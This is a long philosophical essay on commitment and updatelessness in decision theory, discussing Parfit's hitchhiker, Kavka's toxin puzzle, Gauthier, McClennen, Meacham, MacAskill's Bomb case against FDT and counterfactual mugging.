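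Christiano thinks people mostly disagree about how to describe choices whose consequences they already understand. He discussed this in a conversation about decision theory that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, left out of its main podcast recording as "too confusing and confused". He said most causal decision theorists would accept that, given the chance, they should give up doing what is right and become the kind of person one would want to be. Here "should" applies to the choice of what to become, and "right" describes the later act. Someone who uses "right" for whatever such a person would do could agree with every prediction a causal decision theorist makes and still disagree about which act is right.

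Garfinkel denied that the distinctions are purely semantic. Bensinger thought that even if many of them were, showing this would be a job for philosophers. He also thinks that some people reason their way into worse choices because they misunderstand what they can control. If engineers learned to copy human brains into software, a person could face an exact copy of herself in a prisoner's dilemma. She would defect if she followed CDT and cooperate if she followed UDT, regardless of which act was "right" under either theory. Christiano's view allows for such cases, since he accepts that people will sometimes have to decide whether to do something that is bad for them now because they would have committed to it earlier. A follower of CDT who thought of this before anyone copied her brain would bind herself to cooperate, so the two theories would lead to different choices only if she had not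 done so in time.

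## Does a rational commitment make the later act rational?

A person who decides today how she will act tomorrow is both the programmer and the agent. Even if she wants the same things on both days and forgets nothing in between, the plan that is best today can include an act that looks like a loss tomorrow, because other people respond to what they expect her to do.

Parfit describes the best-known case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). His car breaks down in a desert at midnight, and he offers the only other driver a large reward for taking him home. He has no money with him, so he can only promise to pay on arrival. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also knows that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he already knows he won't pay. The driver can tell he doesn't mean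 the promise and leaves him there for the night.

In the harsher version that Academian and Heighn quote in *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the traveller is close to dying of thirst, and the driver is a selfish expert at reading faces who will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him there. Another online entry, also called *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, sets the price at $1,000 and the value of her life at $1,000,000. This makes the case similar in structure to the transparent Newcomb problem, where seeing the million corresponds to reaching town. If the driver is right 99% of the time, a traveller who would pay can expect 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010, and one who would not can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. The driver need not be very accurate, because if being someone who pays raises her chance of rescue by even a tenth of a percentage point, that is worth $1,000 to her.

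In town, though, she is $1,000 better off if she walks away. A follower of CDT knows in the desert that she will reason like this, and she dies there. Deciding to pay would save her life, but Parfit argues that she cannot decide to keep a promise she knows she will not keep.

### An intention, a bond and a reason

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, built a case around this obstacle. A billionaire offers you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check for the intention. If it finds it, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, hours before you are due to drink. You can then change your mind and keep the money.

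You would gladly be ill for a day in return for a million dollars. But you can see tonight that by tomorrow afternoon, drinking the toxin will gain you nothing. If you plan to change your mind after midnight, you do not intend to drink it. Telling yourself firmly that you will drink it doesn't help either. Kavka concludes that an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act, not a command you can give yourself at will. The million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink, but you have no reason to drink, and people can't intend whatever they like any more than they can believe whatever they like.

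This puzzle has no predictor, because the scanner detects what you intend at midnight and doesn't forecast what you will do in the afternoon. Kavka also rules out any statistical evidence that drinkers tend to win. Either you are the first person to get the offer, or past winners drank less often than past losers.

The puzzle separates three things that usually go together: forming an intention, being unable to go back on it, and having a reason to carry it out. In Kavka's story, your son suggests hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink the toxin. That would give you an excellent reason to drink, so you could easily form the intention, and by the evening you would have the million dollars and be ill. The penalty makes the later act rational by anyone's standard, because it changes what happens if you don't drink. The billionaire's contract forbids such arrangements, along with hypnosis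 and deliberate forgetting.

A person can also bind herself without changing the incentives. Schwarz thinks of someone who commits herself to taking one box as turning her later self into an automaton. She later takes one box without deciding to, because she no longer decides anything. Schwarz holds that nobody can rationally decide to take one box, although a rational agent might end up taking one.

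Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two accounts of binding. In the first, an agent has extra acts, each of which leads directly to the outcome that some plan would have produced. In the second, she has no extra acts, but she has enough willpower to carry out any plan she makes. He points out that willpower doesn't help a strict follower of CDT or EDT. If her plan conforms to her theory, she would have carried it out anyway. If it doesn't, she cannot carry it out and still follow the theory.

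A programmer normally has more power to commit his agent than a person has to commit herself, since he can delete all the code that would let the agent leave without paying the driver. A person can commit herself only if she can find some outside means, such as a contract, a lock or someone who will punish her for not paying.

### From the disposition to the act

If a pill could make the traveller keep her promises, she would be foolish not to take it. Paying later may not be rational, though, even if it was rational to become disposed to pay and paying is what someone with that disposition does.

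David Gauthier gave the best-known defence of this inference in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared a *straightforward maximizer*, who always does what is best for her at the time, with a *constrained maximizer*, who keeps a mutually beneficial agreement when she expects the others to keep it, even if she could gain by breaking it. If people can tell to some extent which kind of person they are dealing with, they will shut straightforward maximizers out of their agreements. Constrained maximizers will therefore do better, even by the selfish standard. Gauthier concluded that it is rational to be a constrained maximizer, and that acting on the disposition is rational too. Anyone who accepts the first claim but denies the second has to say that a constrained maximizer chose well when she acquired the disposition but chooses badly each time she acts on it.

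Parfit is willing to say that. He considers a careful version of the inference, which holds that acting on a motive cannot be irrational if it would be rational to acquire that motive and irrational to get rid of it. His counterexample is "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery", named after the strategist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to start shooting a man's children one by one unless the man opens the safe containing his gold within five minutes. The police need at least fifteen minutes to arrive. If the man hands over the gold, the robber may well kill the whole family anyway, because they could report his car to the police.

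The man drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. When the robber threatens the children, the man replies that he loves them and asks the robber to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he begs for more. Threats are now useless, so the robber can only flee.

Taking the drug was rational, and taking an antidote while the robber was still in the house would have been irrational. But the man's behaviour under the drug is irrational, so a rational commitment doesn't guarantee that the later act is rational, even when undoing the commitment would be irrational. Parfit adds that the man could not have avoided irrationality, since refusing the drug would also have been irrational. He thinks an acceptable theory can have this consequence.

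The drugged man may be a poor comparison for the traveller, because he hardly chooses at all, whereas she knows exactly what she is doing once she is in town. But Parfit also describes Kate, a writer who cares more about the quality of her books than about anything else. She often works until she collapses, and is then depressed for a while. Kate believes that only her happiness matters to how well her life goes, so she regards the overwork as irrational. If she cared less about her books, however, she would find writing boring and be less happy on the whole. She keeps her strong desire to write good books, freely does what she considers irrational, and denies that this makes her an irrational person.

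A defender of Gauthier could answer that the robber responds only to what the man would do. If the robber could see that the man would keep the safe shut whatever happened, a sober refusal would work as well as a drugged one and would be much harder to call crazy. The robbery refutes a principle about motives in general, but not a narrower one about dispositions that leave the agent's reasoning intact.

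Another of Parfit's arguments would also count against the narrower principle. It concerns S, his name for the theory that each of us has most reason to do whatever is best for himself. If nobody could deceive anybody, then under S people would have most reason to become trustworthy. Suppose they could do this only by having a hypnotist convince them that keeping a costly promise is rational. Under S they would have most reason to acquire this belief, but that does not support the belief. If S is true, the belief is false, because S implies that keeping such a promise is irrational. If S is false, it cannot support any conclusion.

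One can put the same dilemma to Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue from the fact that followers of CDT would bind themselves to leave the $1,000. If CDT is true, leaving the money is irrational, and if it is false, its advice about binding doesn't show that leaving the money is rational. They can still use that advice as an objection to CDT, but they would need the premise Garfinkel calls No Self-Effacement, which he and Parfit both reject.

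The disagreement is sharpest when a good disposition leads to a bad result in an unlucky situation. In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, Chappell adapts such a case from Parfit. Anyone can see that Tom will carry out all his threats, however much it harms him. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe shines them, and afterwards takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats, which anyone can also see. Tom then leaves Joe alone until a mental glitch causes Tom to threaten him again. Joe ignores the threat, and the bomb goes off. Chappell thinks Joe was sensible to take the pill but disastrously foolish to ignore the last threat.

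A commenter replied that Joe needs Tom to believe that Joe will ignore threats. Once Tom believes this and changes his behaviour accordingly, Joe's policy is no longer irrational. That seems right for every day when Tom makes no threat, but it doesn't help Joe on the day when Tom slips and makes one.

Gauthier's revised view deals with this case. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994) he asks whether an agent who carries out her plan can expect to do better than if she had never adopted it. Paying passes this test, because the traveller loses $1,000 but would have died without her resolution to pay. Drinking Kavka's toxin also passes, because a millionaire with a day's illness is better off than someone who never formed the intention. Tom fails the test when he detonates the bomb, because he would have lived if he had never threatened anyone. Joe fails it too, because without the pill he would have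 shined the shoes.

The problem with this test is that once the traveller is in town, she can't choose never to have made the plan. She can pay or not pay, and she has been rescued either way. Schwarz objects to FDT's advice about blackmail on the same ground: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." Gauthier's revision gives more sensible verdicts than his original view, but it still needs an argument that an agent should care, when she acts, about how she would have fared without the plan.

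### Keeping to a plan

Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), makes this kind of argument about plans instead of dispositions. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will want to do later and adopts only plans she expects to carry out. In the desert she predicts that she won't pay, so she has nothing to offer the driver. A *resolute* chooser adopts the plan that is best at the outset and then follows it, even where she would have chosen differently without it. McClennen argues that resolution serves a chooser's own aims better, because a sophisticated chooser forgoes gains, or spends money on locks and contracts, to protect herself from a later self who has the same aims.

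Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) starts from the everyday usefulness of plans. People have limited time to think, and they need to coordinate with one another and with their own later acts. They could not do this if they constantly reopened every question. So a reasonable person has habits that determine when she reconsiders a plan, and if those habits are good, she can rationally carry out the plan without reconsidering it.

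A case that Meacham takes from Reed Richter shows how much commitment can help. Weeks ago, Death reliably predicted whether a man would go to Damascus or Aleppo, and is waiting for him in that city. The man is halfway between the two, an hour from each, and jackals will eat him if he is still outside when night falls in five hours. As he walks towards Aleppo, he grows more confident that Death is there, so under CDT he turns round. Then he grows more confident that Death is in Damascus and turns round again. He goes back and forth for four hours, thirsty and tired, until he has just enough time to reach the nearer city. If he had picked a city and stuck to it, he would have arrived in an hour and been no more likely to meet Death.

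This does not settle what the traveller should do in town. She has plenty of time and no doubt about the arithmetic, so if she keeps to her plan, she must do so after reconsidering it. In later work on the toxin puzzle, Bratman himself denied that drinking the toxin would be rational. He thinks a person has reason to stick to a plan in the face of temptation if she would look back at the end and regret having given in. Someone who collected the million and poured the toxin away would not regret it. By this test, a purely selfish traveller has no reason to pay either.

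Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, argue that plans one can still abandon are no help in some cases. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one after another, faster and faster. If she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from Eden. In Meacham's version, the first piece is worth 1/2, the second 1/4 and so on, and expulsion has a value of −10. Taking any single piece can't change whether her total is finite or infinite. So if Eve is sure that her choice about one piece has no influence on the rest, she does better to take it. She therefore takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, although she could have had almost 1 by stopping after enough pieces.

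Eve might resolve to take the first million pieces and stop. But after the millionth, taking one more is still better than refusing it, so she abandons the resolution. If she could bind herself, she could stay in Eden with most of the apple. The bond would have to be extraordinarily strong, because even an independent one-in-ten-million chance of lapsing at each later offer would make her certain to take infinitely many pieces.

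Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve is perfectly rational. In their view, people in such situations are punished "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind." They compare her to an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece and each caring only about her interests. Every adviser is right to recommend taking his piece, but together their recommendations get her expelled. They also reject a further norm for judging the whole sequence, because people only ever face individual decisions.

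Arntzenius and colleagues describe a man called Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent every time. An intention formed at the start to keep saying "1" would make him more likely to win, and they call him irrational if he can form one and doesn't. Fred's intention can work without anything binding him to it because he never has a reason to drop it, whereas Eve has a reason to drop hers at every piece, as the traveller does in town.

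Meacham thinks this defence is too lenient on standard decision theory. It depends on what he calls the Binding Principle: if a theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the result is not a mark against the theory. But an agent who can bind herself has more options, so she faces a different decision. Saying that Eve would be fine if she could bind herself amounts to saying that she would be fine in some other situation. Meacham compares this to defending CDT's advice about Damascus by giving the man a coin whose fall Death cannot predict. With the coin, he has a 50% chance of survival, but that does not show that CDT gives good advice to a man without one. The defence would be reasonable if every theory led an unbound Eve to disaster, but Meacham shows that some do not.

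### Acting as one would have bound oneself to act

An agent could take one box deliberately, on the grounds that agents disposed to take one box do well, instead of turning herself into an automaton that does so. Schwarz counts FDT among several theories that take this approach.

Fisher offers another theory in *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*. He finds important problems in Gauthier's original formulation and tries to repair them. He doesn't think intuitions about cases give strong reason to prefer either his theory or CDT. Instead, he argues that his theory better serves the purposes for which people actually use a notion of rationality. One reader objected that Fisher considers a disposition's effects from too late a moment to deal with a predictor who gathered her evidence before the agent was born.

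Meacham's own proposal is *cohesive decision theory*, in which an agent performs the act that she would have bound herself to perform. In his terms, a decision problem consists of the agent's current degrees of belief, her utilities and the acts available to her. A *comprehensive strategy* assigns one available act to every decision problem. He defines the value of a strategy CS as

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(*w* : CS) × iu(*w*),

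where the sum runs over all possible worlds *w*. Here ic stands for the agent's initial degrees of belief and iu for her initial utilities, and ic(*w* : CS) is the initial probability of *w* on the supposition that she acts in accordance with CS. The agent should perform the act picked out by a strategy that maximizes this value.

The theory has an evidential version and a causal one, which treat that supposition differently. In the transparent Newcomb problem, an agent who follows the evidential version leaves the $1,000 behind, which Meacham counts among the theory's counterintuitive consequences. An agent who follows the causal version should take both boxes if the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born, for the same reason that a programmer who follows CDT writes a program that takes both boxes if the forecast has already been made.

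Meacham notes that his cohesive decision theory, unlike the proposals of Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen, requires no willpower, foresight or earlier promise. If Eve has planned to stop after a million pieces, their rules require her to stop there. Cohesive decision theory only permits her to stop, but it does so even if she has never made a plan.

Meacham thinks it would be arbitrary to use the beliefs a person actually had first, perhaps as an infant, so he prefers the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence. The earlier self whose commitments count may therefore never have existed. Her initial utilities raise a similar problem, since a woman who at first cared only about money and now cares about her friends would have to keep pursuing money. Meacham gives a second formula that uses her current utilities and averages over the initial beliefs she thinks she might have had.

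The theory also has an odd consequence for an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but believes she will probably start drinking if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, and because the theory values each strategy on the assumption that she will follow it, it recommends going. This would be good advice for a programmer, who can write both steps into the code and rely on the second when he chooses the first. But a person who cannot bind herself will probably get drunk if she goes.

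### One commitment for every case

In his "commitment theory" of July 2026, Schmied holds that the agent still performs the later act, but he does not claim that the act is rational. The theory rests on his "great commitment", a general commitment to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to. He considers this commitment good by definition. He compares it to telling yourself tonight to get up early and then getting up, even though you don't feel like it. A traveller who made the commitment before she went into the desert pays the driver in town. She thinks that paying is irrational and would love to leave without paying, but she cannot imagine doing it. Schmied prefers this theory to global CDT because it replaces separate verdicts on acts, rules and dispositions with one instruction.

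The claim that the commitment is good by definition confuses having committed earlier with committing now. It would have been good for a traveller who is already in town to have committed to paying, but it does not follow that committing now is good for her. Suppose she had never heard of the great commitment, and the driver rescued her because he misread her face. At the cash machine, she can commit to paying every future driver but not this one, which saves her $1,000. Her commitment then exempts earlier predictors, as Son-of-CDT does.

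Schmied advises agents to commit as soon as possible, but for this agent that moment has passed. His theory gives her no reason to pay this driver, whereas under FDT or the evidential version of Meacham's theory she should pay whether or not she ever made a commitment. Commitment theory therefore gives the same recommendations as FDT only to agents who committed in time.

A traveller who committed in time to paying may still be able to revoke the commitment. If she can, whether it is rational for her to pay depends on how making the commitment changed her.

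| What the commitment did | Her position at the cash machine | Is paying rational under CDT? |
|---|---|---|
| Created a debt that a court will enforce | Walking away costs more than $1,000 | Yes |
| Made her hate the idea of betraying her past self | Walking away is worse for her than losing $1,000 | Yes |
| Made her unable to walk away | She has only one option | She has nothing to decide |
| Left her options and her preferences as they were | She can keep the $1,000 at no cost | No |

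Schmied's descriptions fit more than one of these rows. In a far more extreme case, he imagines an agent who reaches for the option that would save his life and finds that something stops his hand, which sounds like an inability. But the same agent reflects that he could never live with himself if he broke faith, which sounds like a strong preference. If it is a preference, paying is ordinary self-interest for a person with unusual feelings, like Schwarz's proud victim of blackmail. Kavka also notes that someone who took pride in never releasing herself from a promise to herself could win the billionaire's million, but he stipulates that his reader is not like that.

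Philosophers disagree about the last row. Gauthier and McClennen think that a traveller whose options and preferences are unchanged should still pay, because of the plan she adopted. A follower of CDT thinks she should keep the money. However, a traveller who accepts CDT and understands her own situation would not reach this choice, because she would foresee in the desert that she was going to revoke the commitment and so, like Kavka's reader, could not sincerely make it.

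Schmied describes what holds the traveller to her word as a new sense of "acting correctly", something like loyalty to her past self, which he places outside decision theory. If loyalty gives her a reason to pay, that reason belongs in a theory of what she should do, weighed against the $1,000, and paying may be rational after all. If it gives her no reason, the commitment has only made paying unavoidable. A programmer can be satisfied with that, since his agent gets its ride whether or not paying is rational. But a traveller who finds that she can still walk away has to decide whether to pay, and her earlier expectation of having no choice doesn't settle what she should do.

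## Should the agent judge by present or original information?

A traveller who has reached town knows that the driver rescued her, which she could not have known in the desert. If she follows UDT, she still evaluates each policy using the probabilities she had in the desert, so she pays the driver $1,000. In other cases, following the same rule can lead to an agent's death.

### The bomb in the left box

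In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines that you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and if you take it, you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to predict your choice. If the simulation took Right, she put a bomb in Left, and if it took Left, she put nothing there. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. In a note, she says she predicted you would take Right, so she put the bomb in Left. You have a happy life, you are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your behaviour again.

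Wei Dai points out in a comment that the story leaves open what the simulation sees. If it sees no bomb, it will take Left. A bomb can then appear only by mistake, and what you would do on seeing one doesn't affect the prediction, so even UDT would have you take Right. MacAskill's case therefore needs a simulation that sees the bomb and the note.

Suppose a programmer chooses the agent's policy before the predictor runs her simulation, and let D be the dollar loss that would be as bad as burning to death. If the agent would take Left on seeing a bomb, it sees one only when the predictor errs, so its expected loss is D × 10⁻²⁴. If it would take Right, it almost always sees a bomb and pays $100. The programmer therefore prefers an agent that takes Left unless D is more than about $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output.

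The agent that sees the bomb has a simpler choice between paying $100 and burning to death. Under CDT and EDT, it pays. Under FDT, it takes Left, because it imagines its decision function returning "Left" in the simulation too, in which case there would be no bomb and it would save $100.

MacAskill thinks this violates *Guaranteed Payoffs*, a principle that any plausible decision theory should respect. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would bring should choose the act with the highest utility. The agent in front of the bomb knows what both boxes contain and what will follow from taking each, yet under FDT it takes the worse one. To the objection that nobody is ever completely certain of such facts, MacAskill replies that an agent is certain of whatever it counts as its evidence, and that a similar principle would cover near-certainty.

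Several commenters replied that Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids the traveller to pay once she is in town, and forbids an agent to leave the $1,000 when it can see the million. They took this as a reason to doubt the principle. These examples will not persuade a follower of CDT, who accepts both verdicts. But they show that Guaranteed Payoffs is not neutral between CDT and UDT, since anyone who accepts it has already rejected UDT's answer to the transparent Newcomb problem.

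Another commenter complained that Bomb exploits people's poor grasp of tiny probabilities. Most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 and carried a one in 10²⁴ chance of burning them to death, although they take larger risks for less every day. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. If the predictor errs once in 100 predictions, a policy of taking Left costs $10 on average and a policy of taking Right costs $99. An agent that sees the fine in Left still loses $900 more by taking Left than by taking Right. The disagreement is the same, but following the policy of taking Left no longer looks insane.

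The error rate of one in 10²⁴ is also hard to accept, because a real agent could hardly be that sure of anything it had heard about a predictor. Suppose the programmer thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the story is false and the bomb is in Left whatever the agent would do. A policy of taking Left then has an expected loss of about a millionth of D, so if D is more than about $100 million, he prefers an agent that takes Right. Some of the horror at FDT's advice may come from doubts that the story rules out, and an agent following UDT would act on those doubts if it had them from the start.

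### Demski's defence

Demski answers that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a definite way of putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's *construction*. In Bomb, the predictor constructs the problem by simulating an agent and then deciding whether to plant the bomb, with an error rate of one in 10²⁴. This process determines how likely an agent with a given policy is to see a bomb. Demski judges a policy by its average result over everything the construction might produce, and by that standard taking Left is best.

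On this view, two problems can differ even though the agent has the same options and the same certain knowledge in both. Suppose someone simply tells an agent that Left contains a bomb and that Right costs $100. Followers of CDT and EDT would see no difference between this problem and MacAskill's, but Demski considers them radically different. In the first problem, the agent's policy doesn't affect whether there is a bomb, so the agent should take Right. In MacAskill's problem, a policy of taking Left almost always keeps the bomb out of the box.

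Demski admits that UDT in a sense changes the problem, because MacAskill describes it from the viewpoint of someone who has already seen the bomb. But he thinks he is justified in using the earlier probabilities, because MacAskill's description includes them. An error rate of one in 10²⁴ implies that an agent who takes Left would nearly always have found the box empty.

If the predictor never erred, an agent that takes Left could never face a bomb, because its way of deciding would make that situation impossible. Demski thinks this is good, and cites a piece titled with Soares's slogan, "Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent." If the predictor is fallible, a decision can only make the bad outcome very unlikely, so it will still happen occasionally.

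Demski compares the unlucky agent to a gambler who has lost a bet at excellent odds. The loss does not prove that he was wrong to bet, because a good strategy can sometimes lose. A MIRI employee makes the same point using air travel. Condemning FDT for the one case in 10²⁴ where it loses is like calling the passengers of a crashed plane fools for boarding it.

A critic can reply that the agent is no longer betting. Unlike the gambler, whose money is gone whatever he does next, the agent in front of the bomb can still pay $100 and live. Likewise, a passenger who finds a parachute on a failing plane has no reason to leave it behind just because his odds were excellent when he boarded.

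But using a parachute does not make planes more likely to fail, whereas a policy of taking Right makes a bomb almost certain. A bomb is unlikely only for agents that would take Left even if they saw one. Both sides can accept this. They disagree about whether it gives the agent any reason to take Left once it sees the bomb. Demski's notion of a construction gives a clear sense in which the policy of taking Left is best, but it does not show that an agent should care how well its policy does in cases it knows are not its own.

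### Why the agent still uses what it sees

An agent who judges by her original probabilities can still use ordinary evidence. In MacAskill's sandwich example, the woman who discovers that she prefers hummus should choose it even by that standard. As Demski describes it, she uses her original probabilities to judge how good it is to choose avocado *in response to* finding that she prefers hummus, rather than whether avocado was a good bet before she tasted anything. That response matters only in the cases where she does prefer hummus, and in all of those it gives her the wrong sandwich.

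A follower of UDT can also treat a bomb as ordinary evidence. Suppose a coin toss decides whether there is a bomb in Left, and nobody predicts her choice. The best policy is to look, and to pay the $100 for Right only if the bomb is there. She follows this policy because what she does on seeing a bomb affects neither the chance of one nor what she gets when there is none. The MIRI employee admits to having been misled for a while by the word "updatelessness", which sounded like advice to ignore one's surroundings.

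### Counterfactual mugging

An agent that leaves the $1,000 beside a visible million at least gets the million. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case in which the agent that follows the best policy gets nothing for it. A completely trustworthy predictor called Omega tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You had never heard of this arrangement before the toss, and you will never meet Omega again.

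Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the coin lands tails, paying costs $100 and brings no benefit. Some physicists think that every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some branch of the universe, so a version of you might really be collecting the $10,000. To set this possibility aside, Nesov stipulates that the coin lands tails in practically all the branches.

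According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, agents that follow CDT or EDT refuse to pay, while those that follow UDT pay. In his notes to the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Bensinger adds that an agent following timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky proposed before FDT, would also refuse. Such an agent treats itself as choosing for all its copies, so it takes one box in Newcomb's problem, but it still updates on what it sees.

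In the same exchange, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks for a case where an agent that compares policies by its current probabilities acts differently from one that compares them by its original probabilities. Demski gives him counterfactual mugging. Once the coin has landed tails, the first agent gives heads a probability of zero. It calculates that a policy of paying is worth −$100 and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, so it refuses. The second agent still gives heads a probability of one half, so it pays. Choosing policies instead of acts is therefore not enough to make an agent pay the mugger.

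One reader argues for paying by supposing that the coin had landed heads. Omega tells you that it would have given you $10,000, but it found that you would have refused to pay $100 on tails. You would then wish you were someone who pays. Heads and tails were equally likely, so you should want to be such a person now, and such a person pays when the coin lands tails. The last step infers that an act is rational from the fact that the disposition behind it is good, and Parfit rejects that inference. His objection may be easier to accept here than in the desert case, since the traveller at least owes her life to being someone who pays.

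Another commenter compared paying Omega to repaying a neighbour, but people's willingness to repay the neighbour gives little support to paying Omega. In the commenter's story, a company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two tickets remain, one of which must win. While you are out, your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Most of those who answered would give Bob his $100 back, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But you will see Bob again and you want him to do you such favours in future, and neither is true of Omega. The commenter also doesn't say that Bob would have kept the winnings if you were someone who wouldn't repay him.

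A symmetrical version avoids the complaint that the agent pays for something that never happens. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if it would have paid after the opposite result. An agent that always pays ends up with $9,900 either way, while one that always refuses ends up with nothing. A follower of CDT still refuses, because the prediction about the other result is already fixed and paying only subtracts $100 from what he gets. The case now resembles Newcomb's problem, and people will probably divide over it in the same way. So it may persuade a one-boxer that responses to unreal situations can matter, but it doesn't show that he should pay in Nesov's version, where the coin has already ruled out any reward.

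Whether an agent should give weight to a result it knows did not occur may involve more than choice. Schmied thinks that defenders of FDT and UDT identify the correct act but do not properly explain why it is correct. In his view, studying decision theory inevitably leads to metaphysics.

### How far back should the agent go?

The value of $4,950 depends on using the beliefs you would have had at a moment when you knew about Omega but not about the toss. In Nesov's story you never had those beliefs, because you learned of both at once.

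To show why the moment matters, a commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invents a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. You have a box that contains either Omega or No-mega, but you don't know which. If the probability that No-mega is inside is *p*, a policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth *p* × $10,000. Refusing is better if *p* is more than about 33%.

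The following table takes *p* to be one half and supposes that Omega comes out of the box and the coin lands tails.

| What the agent counts as known | Value of paying Omega | Value of refusing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that one of the two is in the box | $2,475 | $5,000 | Refuse |
| That Omega came out | $4,950 | $0 | Pay |
| That Omega came out and the coin landed tails | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |

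The recommendation changes twice as the agent takes account of more information. One defender of paying answered at first that an agent should give No-mega little weight after it has met Omega, but he withdrew this when he saw that an agent's response to Omega can affect what it receives in worlds where Omega never appears. A critic in the same discussion argues that if the agent should ignore the result of the toss, it seems arbitrary to let it use the fact that it met Omega, and that if it should use everything it knows, it should keep its $100.

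A programmer naturally uses the probabilities he holds when he writes the code. But the agent's choice then depends on what he happened to know at the time. If he thought Omega and No-mega were equally likely, his agent refuses to pay Omega, even if it later learns that No-mega does not exist. A programmer who had known this at the start would have wanted the agent to pay.

An agent that nobody programmed has no such date to go back to. Demski calls this a basic problem with UDT. He asks which prior the agent should use, how much information it should set aside, and whether realistic agents have a prior at all or only a series of partly coherent states of belief. These questions don't arise in his defence of FDT's choice in Bomb, because the problem supplies the probabilities. Outside a thought experiment, someone has to decide what the construction was. In the exchange with Carlsmith, Demski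 said he thought it reasonable to believe that updatelessness is doomed and that paying the mugger needs some other justification.

Dai, who invented UDT, is no longer sure that it is even on the right track. His *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) lists problems he considers mostly wide open. In the discussion that followed, one researcher argued that no prior is uniquely correct, because agents tend to do well in the kinds of universe their prior makes likely, and no prior does best in every universe. Dai had already said that he would find it unsatisfying if the choice of prior turned out to be arbitrary.

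*Updatelessness* works well only if the original probabilities are good enough to keep using. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) accepts that an agent that wants only to maximise expected value by some prior should be updateless. But in the discussion of that post, its writer suggests that updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they can have *trapped priors*, mistaken starting assumptions that later experience cannot correct, and because they may coordinate badly with one another. A programmer who suspects that his own probabilities are wrong thus has some reason to let the agent abandon them, even though the updateless agent does best by those same probabilities.

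### When the coin is a mathematical fact

An agent can be uncertain about the result of a calculation it has not done, just as it can be uncertain about a coin it has not seen. In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Omega replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The digit is 8, which is even, so Omega asks the agent for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, provided the agent was one that would pay if the digit were even.

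The digit could not have been odd, but Nesov thinks this makes no difference. The next digit, for example, is 5. To decide whether to hand over the $10,000, Omega must work out what the agent would do if this odd digit were even. It cannot run the agent's program unchanged, because the program would calculate that the digit is odd. In Nesov's account, Omega instead finds the part of the program that calculates whether the digit is odd, replaces the answer with its opposite, and runs the rest.

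A commenter asked whether an agent should also pay if Omega used the parity of 1 instead of a digit of pi, and how anyone could calculate what the agent would do if 1 were even. Nesov replied that this would be harder, because knowledge that 1 is odd affects so much of a mind, whereas knowledge of a remote digit of pi comes from one procedure. The commenter concluded that the question has no objective answer and that Omega's result would depend on how Omega was built. The difficulty goes away if Omega asks only what the agent would do if someone *told* it that the digit was even, because Omega can then give the agent's program that message and observe the output.

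*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) considers the same problem from the programmer's side. An AI system has to write a program that will face Omega, and any money the program wins or loses will be the system's. The bet depends on whether the millionth digit of pi is odd, which the program will be able to calculate but the system cannot calculate in time. The system only has to decide whether the program should pay if asked, which amounts to deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the system thinks odd and even are equally likely, it accepts the bet by writing a program that pays.

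The digit may be as obvious to the program as 2 + 2 = 4. In that case, the program pays $100 for the sake of a situation it can prove is impossible. To agree with the system that wrote it, the program must keep a fixed "logical prior" and continue to care about worlds in which mathematics is different. The post presents this conclusion as startling and raises the question of whether it can be avoided.

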